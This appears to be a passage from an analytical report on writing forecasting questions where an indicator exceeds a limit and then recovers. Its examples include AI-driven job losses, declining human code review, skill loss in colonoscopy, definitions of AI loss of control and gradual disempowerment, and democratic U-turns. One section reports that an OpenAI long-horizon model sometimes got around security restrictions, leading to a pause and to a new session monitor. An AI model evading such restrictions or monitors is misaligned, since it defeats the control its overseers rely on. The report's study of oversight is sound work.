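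On the revised figures, the overshoot had a magnitude of 4.8 percentage points and a duration of four months. The *accumulated excess* is the sum of each month's points above the limit, here 4.8 + 3.2 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 9.2 point-months. A whole year at just under 10.8% would give the same total with a much lower peak, so the accumulated excess can't replace magnitude and duration.

The first releases give a magnitude of 4.7 points and an accumulated excess of 9.3. The difference from the revised figures hardly matters with a limit of 10%, but the question "Will unemployment reach 14.8%?" resolves no on the first release for April and yes on the revised one.

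The return also came sooner than official forecasters expected. In July 2020 the Congressional Budget Office projected an unemployment rate of 10.5% for the fourth quarter, as the White House pointed out when the August figures appeared.

Whether the labour market had recovered by the end of the year depends on the indicator. In December there were still 9.8 million (6.5%) fewer jobs outside farming than in February, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The unemployment rate looked better partly because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

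These figures are a poor guide to how fast job losses from AI would reverse. The official unemployment count includes people waiting to return from a temporary layoff, and a restaurant that closed in April could call back its cooks in July. But a worker replaced by a machine usually has no job to go back to.

### What happened to the telephone operators

In the early 1900s, operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied how this affected the women who already had these jobs and younger women who might otherwise have taken them.

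AT&T automated different cities in different years, so the researchers could compare successive groups of young women in the same city before and after its first switchover. This kept them from mistaking a national event such as the Depression for an effect of the machines. To study existing operators, they linked women's records in the 1920 and 1930 censuses to the same women's records ten years later. They compared operators with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, in cities that automated and in cities that didn't.

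*Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of the research on the Cato Institute's website, shows how much the number of operators' jobs fell. Feigenbaum and Gross report the other two results in the table.

| What the researchers measured | What happened after automation | How one might record it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of young, white, American-born women working as operators | A swift, permanent fall of 50% to 80% | Permanent exceedance |
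| Overall employment of later groups of young women | No reduction | No lasting loss |
| Women who were operators when their city automated | Ten years later, more likely to be in lower-paying work or not working | Lasting harm |

Later groups found other work because clerical and service jobs grew, including some that hadn't existed before. People can cite the second row to argue that automation creates as many jobs as it destroys, or the third to argue that it ruins the workers it replaces, and both rows describe the same event accurately. If forecasters had asked in 1920 whether young women's employment would be at its earlier level in 1940, the question would have resolved yes, but the answer would not have shown what happened to the operators.

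A census taken every ten years also answers only "state on a date" questions. A woman who lost her job in 1921, went two years without work and then found an equally good job would look unharmed in 1930. The study can therefore show that some harm lasted a decade, but it will miss much of the harm that ended sooner.

### When employment itself does not recover

Other jobs grew quickly where the operators' successors lived. This did not happen in American factory towns in the 2000s, when Chinese exports surged after the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations and China joined the World Trade Organization. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes how the upheaval reshaped these towns' labour markets over the following two decades. Imports, like automation, can make a person's work unnecessary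 even though the product is still sold.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, by how heavily their industries competed with Chinese goods. The competition stopped intensifying in 2010, so the researchers could follow the exposed areas for nine years afterwards. In 2019 these areas still had lower manufacturing employment, overall employment and income per person than they would have had with less competition. From 2000 to 2019, competition reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, a little over half of the actual decline.

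The presentation accompanying the study suggests that the losses lasted because jobs outside manufacturing barely grew to compensate and few people left the affected areas. Cheaper imports saved consumers money, but even on generous assumptions about those savings, average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, according to the study's abstract.

Other economists dispute these findings, mainly the size of the effects. A critique published by AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that correcting problems in the original research tends to cut the estimated effect by more than half. Even if the effect is smaller, it could last just as long.

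A national indicator would not have shown any of this. US unemployment averaged 3.7% in 2019, its lowest annual average of the decade. A question about whether national unemployment had recovered from the China shock by 2019 would have resolved yes, although employment in the most exposed areas was still depressed.

Recovery can therefore fail for the displaced workers or for local employment as a whole. In the operators' cities, young women's employment held up, but many of the displaced women never recovered. In the factory towns, even local employment had not recovered nine years after the pressure stopped growing. It is hard to know which case AI will resemble more. Much depends on whether new kinds of work appear near the people who need them, and AI can already do some of the clerical work that young women moved into in the 1920s and 1930s.

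New jobs may also come late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses records going back to 1978 to separate the jobs that existing US firms gain or lose from those that new firms add. It argues that losses show up before job creation does. Groups of new firms kept about 80% of the jobs they started with, so each group adds to employment for years. If this pattern holds for AI, the early data will look worse than the eventual result, and a forecasting question with a short deadline for jobs to return could miss the recovery.

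### Young workers and AI

The most detailed evidence on AI and young workers' jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared the top two fifths with the other three.

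They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. A question about total US employment would so far have no job loss to record.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The researchers say that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (89 is 19% less than 110, if both groups started at 100). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

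The researchers don't claim that AI caused all of this, and their checks give good reasons for caution. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Once the researchers accounted for how many people in each occupation have degrees, the difference shrank to 9 points. After they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and they could no longer rule out chance. Some differences between the occupations began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

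Education may not be a rival explanation, though. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so AI may be affecting graduates' jobs because they rely on that knowledge. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. That pattern is hard to explain by interest rates alone, and I think it makes some effect of AI on young workers more likely than not.

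Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same trouble in the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers. They used only summers because unemployment among new graduates is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. The unemployment rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%, according to a Greek account of the study, Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. That was higher than in 2025 but within the normal range.

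Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no statistically significant rise in 2026. The graduates also didn't fare significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely. Remote work is also part of a wider dispute over whether AI is to blame for graduates' difficulties. The Harvard economist David Deming isn't convinced that it is, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

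The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but isn't counted among programmers in ADP's payroll data. The household survey Fairlie and Wu used also includes far fewer recent graduates than ADP's records, so they could have missed a moderate effect. But if AI had kept large numbers of graduates from finding any work, they would probably have seen it.

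Results from other countries are just as mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of Sweden that found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs. A study of Germany found no statistically significant effect after accounting for remote work and the recession. Across 110 economies, online job adverts fell in exposed occupations relative to others, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones.

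### Who would benefit if hiring recovered

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Firms did not dismiss young workers in exposed jobs at a higher rate. Most of the people affected are therefore not displaced workers in the usual sense, since many never got the job. By contrast, the automation of telephone operators' work hurt the women who already had the jobs, while those who came after them did fine.

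This makes a recovery easy to misread. By December 2026, nobody who was between 22 and 25 when ChatGPT came out will still be in that age group. If firms start hiring 22-year-olds normally in 2028, the indicator will recover, but for entirely different people. A graduate of 2024 who spent four years in unrelated work will be too old to appear in the figures, and employers may prefer someone straight out of university.

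The 19% gap compares exposed jobs with other jobs, so it could also narrow because other jobs are lost. If the index for exposed jobs stayed at 89 while a recession pushed the index for other jobs from 110 down to 95, the gap would shrink to about 6% with no recovery in exposed jobs. A question writer who wants to know whether exposed jobs return should ask about their number as well as the gap.

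Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who on the whole expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for entry-level staff than for experienced workers. In an experiment within the survey, some managers imagined needing more capacity for standardised tasks, and others for tasks that require judgement. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Junior hiring might therefore recover if firms give beginners harder work, although the new jobs would suit some applicants better than others.

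Rost and Stephany also ask how firms will train beginners into experienced workers if AI takes over the tasks they used to learn on. A shortage of experienced workers would take years to appear, and could come after junior hiring had returned to normal.

In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they do not know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse". If one accepts that young workers in exposed jobs have crossed a limit at all, their status should therefore be "outcome open".

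### Employers that hired people back

Some employers have already reversed job cuts they made because of automation. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut more than 40 customer service jobs in 2025 and gave the work to an AI voice bot. Call volume rose, and the bank cancelled the cuts, admitting that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*.

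The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again the same year. KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Klarna still uses automated systems for routine enquiries, so this is a partial return, unlike the bank's restoration of the jobs it had cut.

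Ford doesn't really belong on this list, though news reports often include it. It said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, the hiring and promotions took place over three years, some of the engineers came from suppliers, and Ford hasn't said that it dismissed all of them because of AI.

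It is uncertain how common such reversals are. Robert Half surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had eliminated a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for that exact role. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* gives 29% for what appears to be the same survey. Both figures are shares of managers who reported a rehire, not shares of lost jobs that came back, so a manager whose company cut 500 jobs and refilled one could truthfully answer yes.

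Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, reported in March 2026 that 32% of organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI later had to rehire. SHL, which sells recruitment tests, surveyed more than 1,000 US workers in June and July. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* reports the result inconsistently. According to the headline, nearly one in five workers displaced by AI were asked to return. According to the text, nearly one in five of *all* the workers surveyed had lost a job to AI and then been asked back, which is hard to believe because many other sources find no widespread displacement. All three companies also stand to gain if employers believe they need help with staffing.

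Payroll records are better evidence, though narrower in scope. Visier, a workforce analytics firm, examined data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that this share had been steady for several years and had recently begun to rise. The figure covers layoffs for any reason, so it doesn't measure how often AI layoffs are reversed.

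Visier tracked people, while Robert Half asked about roles. These measures can differ because a company can refill every role it cut without rehiring anyone it dismissed, and the new employees may live in another country. Forrester, a research firm, predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, but that most would move the work to cheaper labour abroad. Those companies would then recover their headcount without restoring employment in the original country.

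Employers' accounts may also overstate or understate reversals. Some employers blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, so rehiring after those cuts is weak evidence about automation. Others don't announce their reversals because shareholders had liked the cuts. The documented cases show that AI displacement can reverse at a single firm within months, but they don't support an estimate of how much of it will.

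### What published forecasts would record

Forecasts about AI and jobs vary as much in their wording as the questions about 2020 did. The table sorts five forecasts by type, including the Congressional Budget Office's pandemic projection as an example of a question about a fixed period. The last column assumes that many people lose their jobs and that employment then recovers before the forecast's deadline, if it has one.

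| Forecast | Type | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025: US unemployment could rise to 10–20% within five years | Ever crossed, or maximum | The loss, but not the recovery |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2020: 10.5% unemployment in the fourth quarter | State on a date | Neither the loss nor the recovery |
| German managers, 2026: AI's effect on their firm's hiring over two years | Average over a period | A smaller loss, or none |
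| Gartner, 2026: half of businesses that cut customer service jobs will refill them by 2027 | Ever crossed, upwards | The refilling, even if it doesn't last |
| Goldman Sachs: AI could displace 6–7% of US workers, probably temporarily | Unclear | Both, but with no date for the return |

Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted*, reports that Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that unemployment "could rise to between 10 and 20 percent within five years". Suppose unemployment reaches 12% in 2028 and is down to 5% by May 2030. Most people would say he was right, because the rate did rise that far within five years. Someone who took him to mean the rate at the end of the five years would say he was wrong. If the rate instead peaked at 25%, he would be right that it would cross 10% but wrong about the maximum.

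The unemployment rate alone wouldn't show whether AI was responsible either. If someone had made the same forecast in 2019, the pandemic would have made it come true within a year. A test of the cause would be hard to write, since economists with millions of payroll records still can't agree on AI's effect on young workers.

The German managers answered a question about AI's effect on hiring over two years combined. A firm that hired nobody in the first year because of AI, then hired twice as many people as usual in the second, could truthfully report no effect, and its answer would not show the first-year hiring freeze.

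The research firm Gartner forecast the recovery itself, which is unusual. TechSpot reports that Gartner expects half of the businesses that eliminated customer service positions to "rename and refill them by 2027". The forecast counts businesses, so a company that refilled 10 of 1,000 positions might count as much as one that refilled them all. It also has no rule for a company that refills the jobs in 2026 and cuts them again in 2028. Because the jobs would have new names, whoever resolves the question would also have to decide whether a "customer experience adviser" does the old job.

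Goldman Sachs comes closest to forecasting an overshoot, because it expects job losses and then a recovery. But "temporary" could mean two years or twenty, and the recovery could follow the same pattern as it did for the telephone operators. Employment might return to its old level by 2040 because people now at school find new kinds of work, while many of those who lost their jobs in the 2020s never earn as much again.

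## Can human oversight of AI be lost and regained, and what would count as recovery?

People have already lost some oversight of AI, and in at least one case they have regained it. In 2026 OpenAI paused its staff's use of a new model and later restored limited access with closer monitoring. At one software company, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% while AI took over writing most of the code, and that decline has not reversed so far.

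These cases involve different kinds of oversight. OpenAI needed better technical controls, while the software company needed more of its reviewers' time. If a forecasting question referred only to the recovery of "human oversight", people would argue about which kind it meant.

### Four parts of oversight

One can check whether people still oversee an AI system by asking whether any rule requires them to check it, whether they do, whether they would notice a mistake, and whether they could stop it. Each question needs its own indicator.

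| Part | Possible indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Share of high-risk decisions that by law need a person's approval | People can ignore a duty that is still in force |
| Actual practice | Share of AI-written work that a person reviews before use | A quick glance counts as much as an hour's work |
| Human skill | Share of deliberately planted faults that people find without AI help | People may try harder in a test than on an ordinary day |
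| Technical means | Share of drills in which staff stop a running system in time | A drill covers only the failures that someone thought of |

These parts can move in opposite directions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes several new legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a risk that companies must assess and reduce. Both date from 2025, the year AI review overtook human review at the software company. Neither covers ordinary code review, and even a law that did would show only what people ought to do.

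The parts of oversight can also recover at different speeds. A parliament can restore a duty with one vote, but a company that has lost its experienced engineers may need years to train new ones.

### Code review at one company

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month.

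Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company closed most of the gap with AI reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

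The percentages understate how much more code now goes without human review. If the human review rate was 89% in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as before. Yet people were probably doing more careful reviewing in total, because the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and there were more reviewers. Oversight would therefore seem to have improved if measured by the number of thorough reviews, but to have declined steeply if measured by the number of unreviewed changes.

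It is hard to tell whether the decline did any harm. Engineers did not revert a larger share of merged changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain later.

The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit staff spending on it, so other firms may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller gap. From early 2024 to mid-2026, people consistently reviewed roughly 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Among accounts that submit very large volumes of code, the review rate fell from around 50% in early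 2024 to below 30%. The researchers chose these accounts by volume, not by AI use, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes. This suggests reviewers were overloaded, not that they trusted AI-written code more.

Some human checking has also shifted to the reviews that AI produces. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of respondents said they check whether comments from AI reviewers are valid. This is a form of oversight too, although the survey figure doesn't show how often or how carefully people do it.

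Suppose the company decides in 2027 that a person must approve every change, and engineers comply by clicking "approve" without reading the changes. The share of changes with a human review would rise to 100%, well above its old level, while the share with a written comment stayed at 21%. The first indicator would have recovered even though oversight had not. The share with a written comment is a better test, though people can also write empty comments.

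Returning to the old level may not be the right aim. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A company that carefully reviews the riskiest 60% of its code could have better oversight than one that skims 89% of it. A question writer who wants to count such selective review as a recovery has to refer to risky code in the resolution criteria from the start.

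### Whether a lost skill comes back

The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who rely on the marks might become worse at finding growths on their own, just as engineers who rely on AI reviewers might become worse at finding faults.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without the software in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The review's search found no other direct evidence of skill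 loss. It cautions that the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, since the doctors were not randomly assigned.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

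| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work. They suggest the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software.

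That is plausible, but nobody has yet observed the same doctors losing the skill and regaining it. The Norwegian team did not measure unaided work during the AI phase, so their doctors may never have lost any skill. The results for the experienced doctors make a *lasting* drop as large as the Polish one look unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths and a smaller drop remains possible. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase and ordinary learning over the intervening months could have hidden a loss.

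*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though it included only six doctors. Even if that result holds up, doctors who have always worked with AI have no earlier unaided level to return to. A question about whether a profession has regained a skill would therefore need a fixed standard, such as the rate that doctors achieved before the software arrived. The question should also be clear about whether it covers the same people or whoever is doing the job by then, as with the young workers in the employment figures.

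### Pausing a model and bringing it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a loss and recovery of technical control. The company had given some staff a model that can work on a problem for very long periods without help. During this limited use, the model sometimes got around security restrictions, which OpenAI's earlier tests had not predicted, and OpenAI paused access.

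It then built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to keep following instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks each whole session, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after staff began using the model again, the company said it had seen no serious circumvention since.

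If this account is accurate, OpenAI ended up with better controls than it had before the pause. But the account is OpenAI's own, it gives no figure for how much more the safeguards caught, and a few weeks is a short time. The company has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often and says this doesn't weaken the safeguards, but outsiders can't check. Users who see many false alarms may also start dismissing them without looking, much as the overloaded reviewers approved code without comment.

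The pause could also mislead anyone counting unwanted actions. With nobody using the model, the count would have dropped to zero before OpenAI had fixed anything. Recovery here means that people can both use the system and control it, so a question writer should measure control only while the system is running.

### How definitions treat a loss that ends

Most well-known definitions of losing control of AI describe something worse than a drop in code review, and several assume the loss is permanent. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. That wording excludes an outcome in which people lose control for ten terrible years and then regain it.

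Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research compared other definitions of loss of control. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, describes AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, has a similar definition. The definition in the EU's code of practice doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes any AI system that operates beyond its intended scope.

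Stix and colleagues propose grading such events on two scales, severity and persistence. By *persistence* they mean how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which is not quite the same as how long it lasts. They distinguish three degrees:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
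- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Suppose that in 2031 the AI agents that run a country's freight network start acting outside anyone's control. Shortages of food and medicine kill several hundred people before engineers regain control eight weeks later.

| Definition | Would these eight weeks count? |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | No, because the loss wasn't permanent |
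| Singapore Consensus and 2025 Safety Report | Only if there was no clear path to regaining control |
| EU code of practice | Probably, since it doesn't require permanence |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, and so would eight minutes |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, as bounded loss of control |

The second row is the hardest to resolve. In the third week the engineers may not have known how to regain control, so the definition applied. By the ninth week they had regained it, and someone looking back could say that a way to do so had existed all along. Unless the resolution criteria specify when to judge the event, it could count while it was happening and stop counting once it was over.

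Bounded loss of control is the closest of these categories to an overshoot, because it describes a severe loss that people manage to end. But it records only that they contained the harm. Engineers might regain control of the freight network by shutting it down or by restarting it with worse safeguards than before, and the event would get the same label.

These definitions also don't fit a gradual decline well. Stix and colleagues classify events, and they left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) fits better because it allows for a partial loss that affects only one area and treats the line between partial and complete loss as a matter of degree. A fall in human review from 89% to 68% could count as a partial loss under that approach, but Stix and colleagues would classify it as a deviation at most.

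### Why a loss might entrench itself

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over society without any sudden takeover by AI, and might then be unable to get it back. They start by observing that companies have always needed workers and customers, and states have always needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some power, because they can strike, quit, vote or refuse to obey.

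If AI systems do more of this work, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied. Losses in one area could then make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, people who earn less have less money to influence politics, and a government that depends less on their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes. No single advance in AI has to cause this, and nobody has to intend it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models this scenario as a chain of events in which AI displaces workers until many cannot afford basic necessities.

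The company He and colleagues studied has a small version of this problem. To raise the share of pull requests with a written comment from 21% back to 39%, reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many as they do now. The company could still do this, but it gets harder each year, because more of the code will never have been read by a person and fewer engineers may remember how the older parts work.

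The argument for entrenchment depends on AI use continuing to grow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People do sometimes interrupt it, as when OpenAI paused its model and the Australian bank cancelled its job cuts. If losing oversight causes visible harm, people may react long before the loss becomes permanent.

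Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those were easy cases. OpenAI and the bank could see the problem quickly, had the authority to fix it, and still had staff who could do the work. A slow loss of influence across a whole economy might not produce an obvious accident, and a country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals. I think this reply is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that such a loss would be permanent. The scenario doesn't specify a level of human influence below which recovery becomes impossible, so it would be hard for people living through the loss to tell whether society had passed that point.

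They don't regard the outcome as inevitable either. They call for more research, regulation and international coordination, which would be pointless if nobody could change course. Until someone can identify the point of no return, a decline in oversight should be recorded as "exceeded, outcome open", however worrying it looks.

### How researchers record the loss and return of democracy

Political scientists have already had to record a gradual decline that sometimes reverses. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores countries on an electoral democracy index from 0 to 1. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, used the index to find countries that became less democratic and then recovered. They called these episodes "democratic turnarounds", though V-Dem now usually says "U-turns". Their rules work as follows:

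1. A decline begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10.
2. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when it barely moves for five years.
3. A later rise of at least 0.10 belongs to the same episode if it starts no more than five years after the decline ended.
4. The researchers then compare the final score with the score before the decline. If the two are within 0.10 of each other, the episode is U-shaped. If the country ends up at least that much more democratic it is J-shaped, and if it ends up that much less democratic it is L-shaped.

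Argentina shows why the fourth rule is useful. Its democracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.11 after a military coup in 1930 and had recovered only to 0.28 by 1933, so the episode is L-shaped. After another coup in 1966, the score fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 but reached 0.57 by 1974, so that episode is U-shaped. A register that recorded only whether democracy had started to recover would treat the two alike.

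The third rule serves the same purpose as a return deadline. Argentina's last dictatorship took power in 1976 and fell in 1983, but the gap between the decline and the rise was six years, which exceeds the five-year limit, so the case doesn't count as a turnaround. Nord and colleagues admit that the limit is arbitrary. They chose it because most countries hold an election within that time, which gives opponents of the government a chance to act.

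The researchers found that 98 declines in democracy reversed, in 65 countries, between 1900 and 2022. That is 48% of the 204 declines that had finished. Of these turnarounds, 93% brought democracy back to roughly its earlier level or above it. The researchers kept another 40 declines separate because they were still under way and their outcomes were unknown.

The unfinished cases matter most for recent decades. Since the mid-1990s, about 70% of finished declines (32 of 46) have turned around. That figure leaves out 40 unfinished declines, which are more likely to be long ones because declines that reverse quickly also finish quickly. If none of the 40 turned around, the recent share would be about 37%. Estimates of how often oversight recovers will have the same problem, because the quick recoveries will be the first cases to close.

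Later V-Dem publications give similar figures. Of the declines between 1900 and 2023 that began in democracies, the V-Dem Institute estimates that 46% reversed after democracy had broken down. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) lists 18 countries that were becoming more democratic, ten of which were making U-turns.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that these recoveries rarely last. They looked at 21 U-turns since 1994 in which a country returned to democracy, and checked whether it then stayed at about the same level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi did, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Five of the U-turns ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to judge them. Even without those five, only two of 16 recoveries lasted, compared with about 82% before 1994.

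Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on what the previous government leaves behind. Its judges and officials stay in their posts, its repressive laws are hard to repeal, and the new leaders often find its extra powers convenient. V-Dem says that Zambia, one of its examples of a U-turn, shows how fragile these recoveries can be. Something similar could happen with AI oversight if a company restored human review after an accident but kept the tight deadlines that had led people to skip it.

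They also point out that 36 of the 68 U-turns since 1900 started and ended in countries that were not democracies. A U-turn means only that a country returned to its earlier level of democracy, which may have been low. Likewise, a company that reviewed 10% of its AI-written code before a decline and later returned to 10% would count as fully recovered, even though its oversight would still be very poor.

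V-Dem has comparable scores for most countries going back more than a century, and nobody has anything like that for AI oversight. A company or regulator could still apply the fourth rule to each part of oversight separately. The figures in this example are invented, and ten percentage points replace V-Dem's 0.10.

| Indicator | 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk decisions that by law need a person's approval | 80% | 40% | 80% | Restored (U) |
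| AI-written changes with a human comment | 40% | 15% | 38% | Restored (U) |
| Planted faults that reviewers find without AI | 70% | 45% | 50% | Still lower (L) |
| Drills in which staff stop the system in time | 60% | 40% | 90% | Better than before (J) |

Reviewers who used to miss three planted faults in ten now miss five, and being able to stop a system quickly is little help if they don't notice that anything is wrong. Averaging the four indicators would hide this loss, because the average would be about 63% in 2026, 35% in 2029 and 65% in 2033, which looks like a complete recovery.

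## How would one write and score a question with an overshoot outcome?

Political scientists can classify declines in democracy after seeing the whole series of scores, but forecasters need the rules in advance because they give probabilities before the outcome is known. The rules must specify how long an indicator has to stay above the limit, how far it has to fall to count as having returned below it, and what happens if the publisher stops releasing the data.

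A search for this report found no published proposal to add an overshoot outcome to questions about AI. The template below is therefore this report's own, although several of its parts come from existing questions and from conservation biology.

### The nearest published questions

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. One of these, about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, has minimum durations. For example, it resolves yes if AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months. It resolves the same way whether the restrictions end in the fourth month or never. Another question combines the arrival of a very capable AI system with a decline in social institutions,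 such as a 30% fall in trust in the police in European countries. It would count that fall even if trust recovered a year later.

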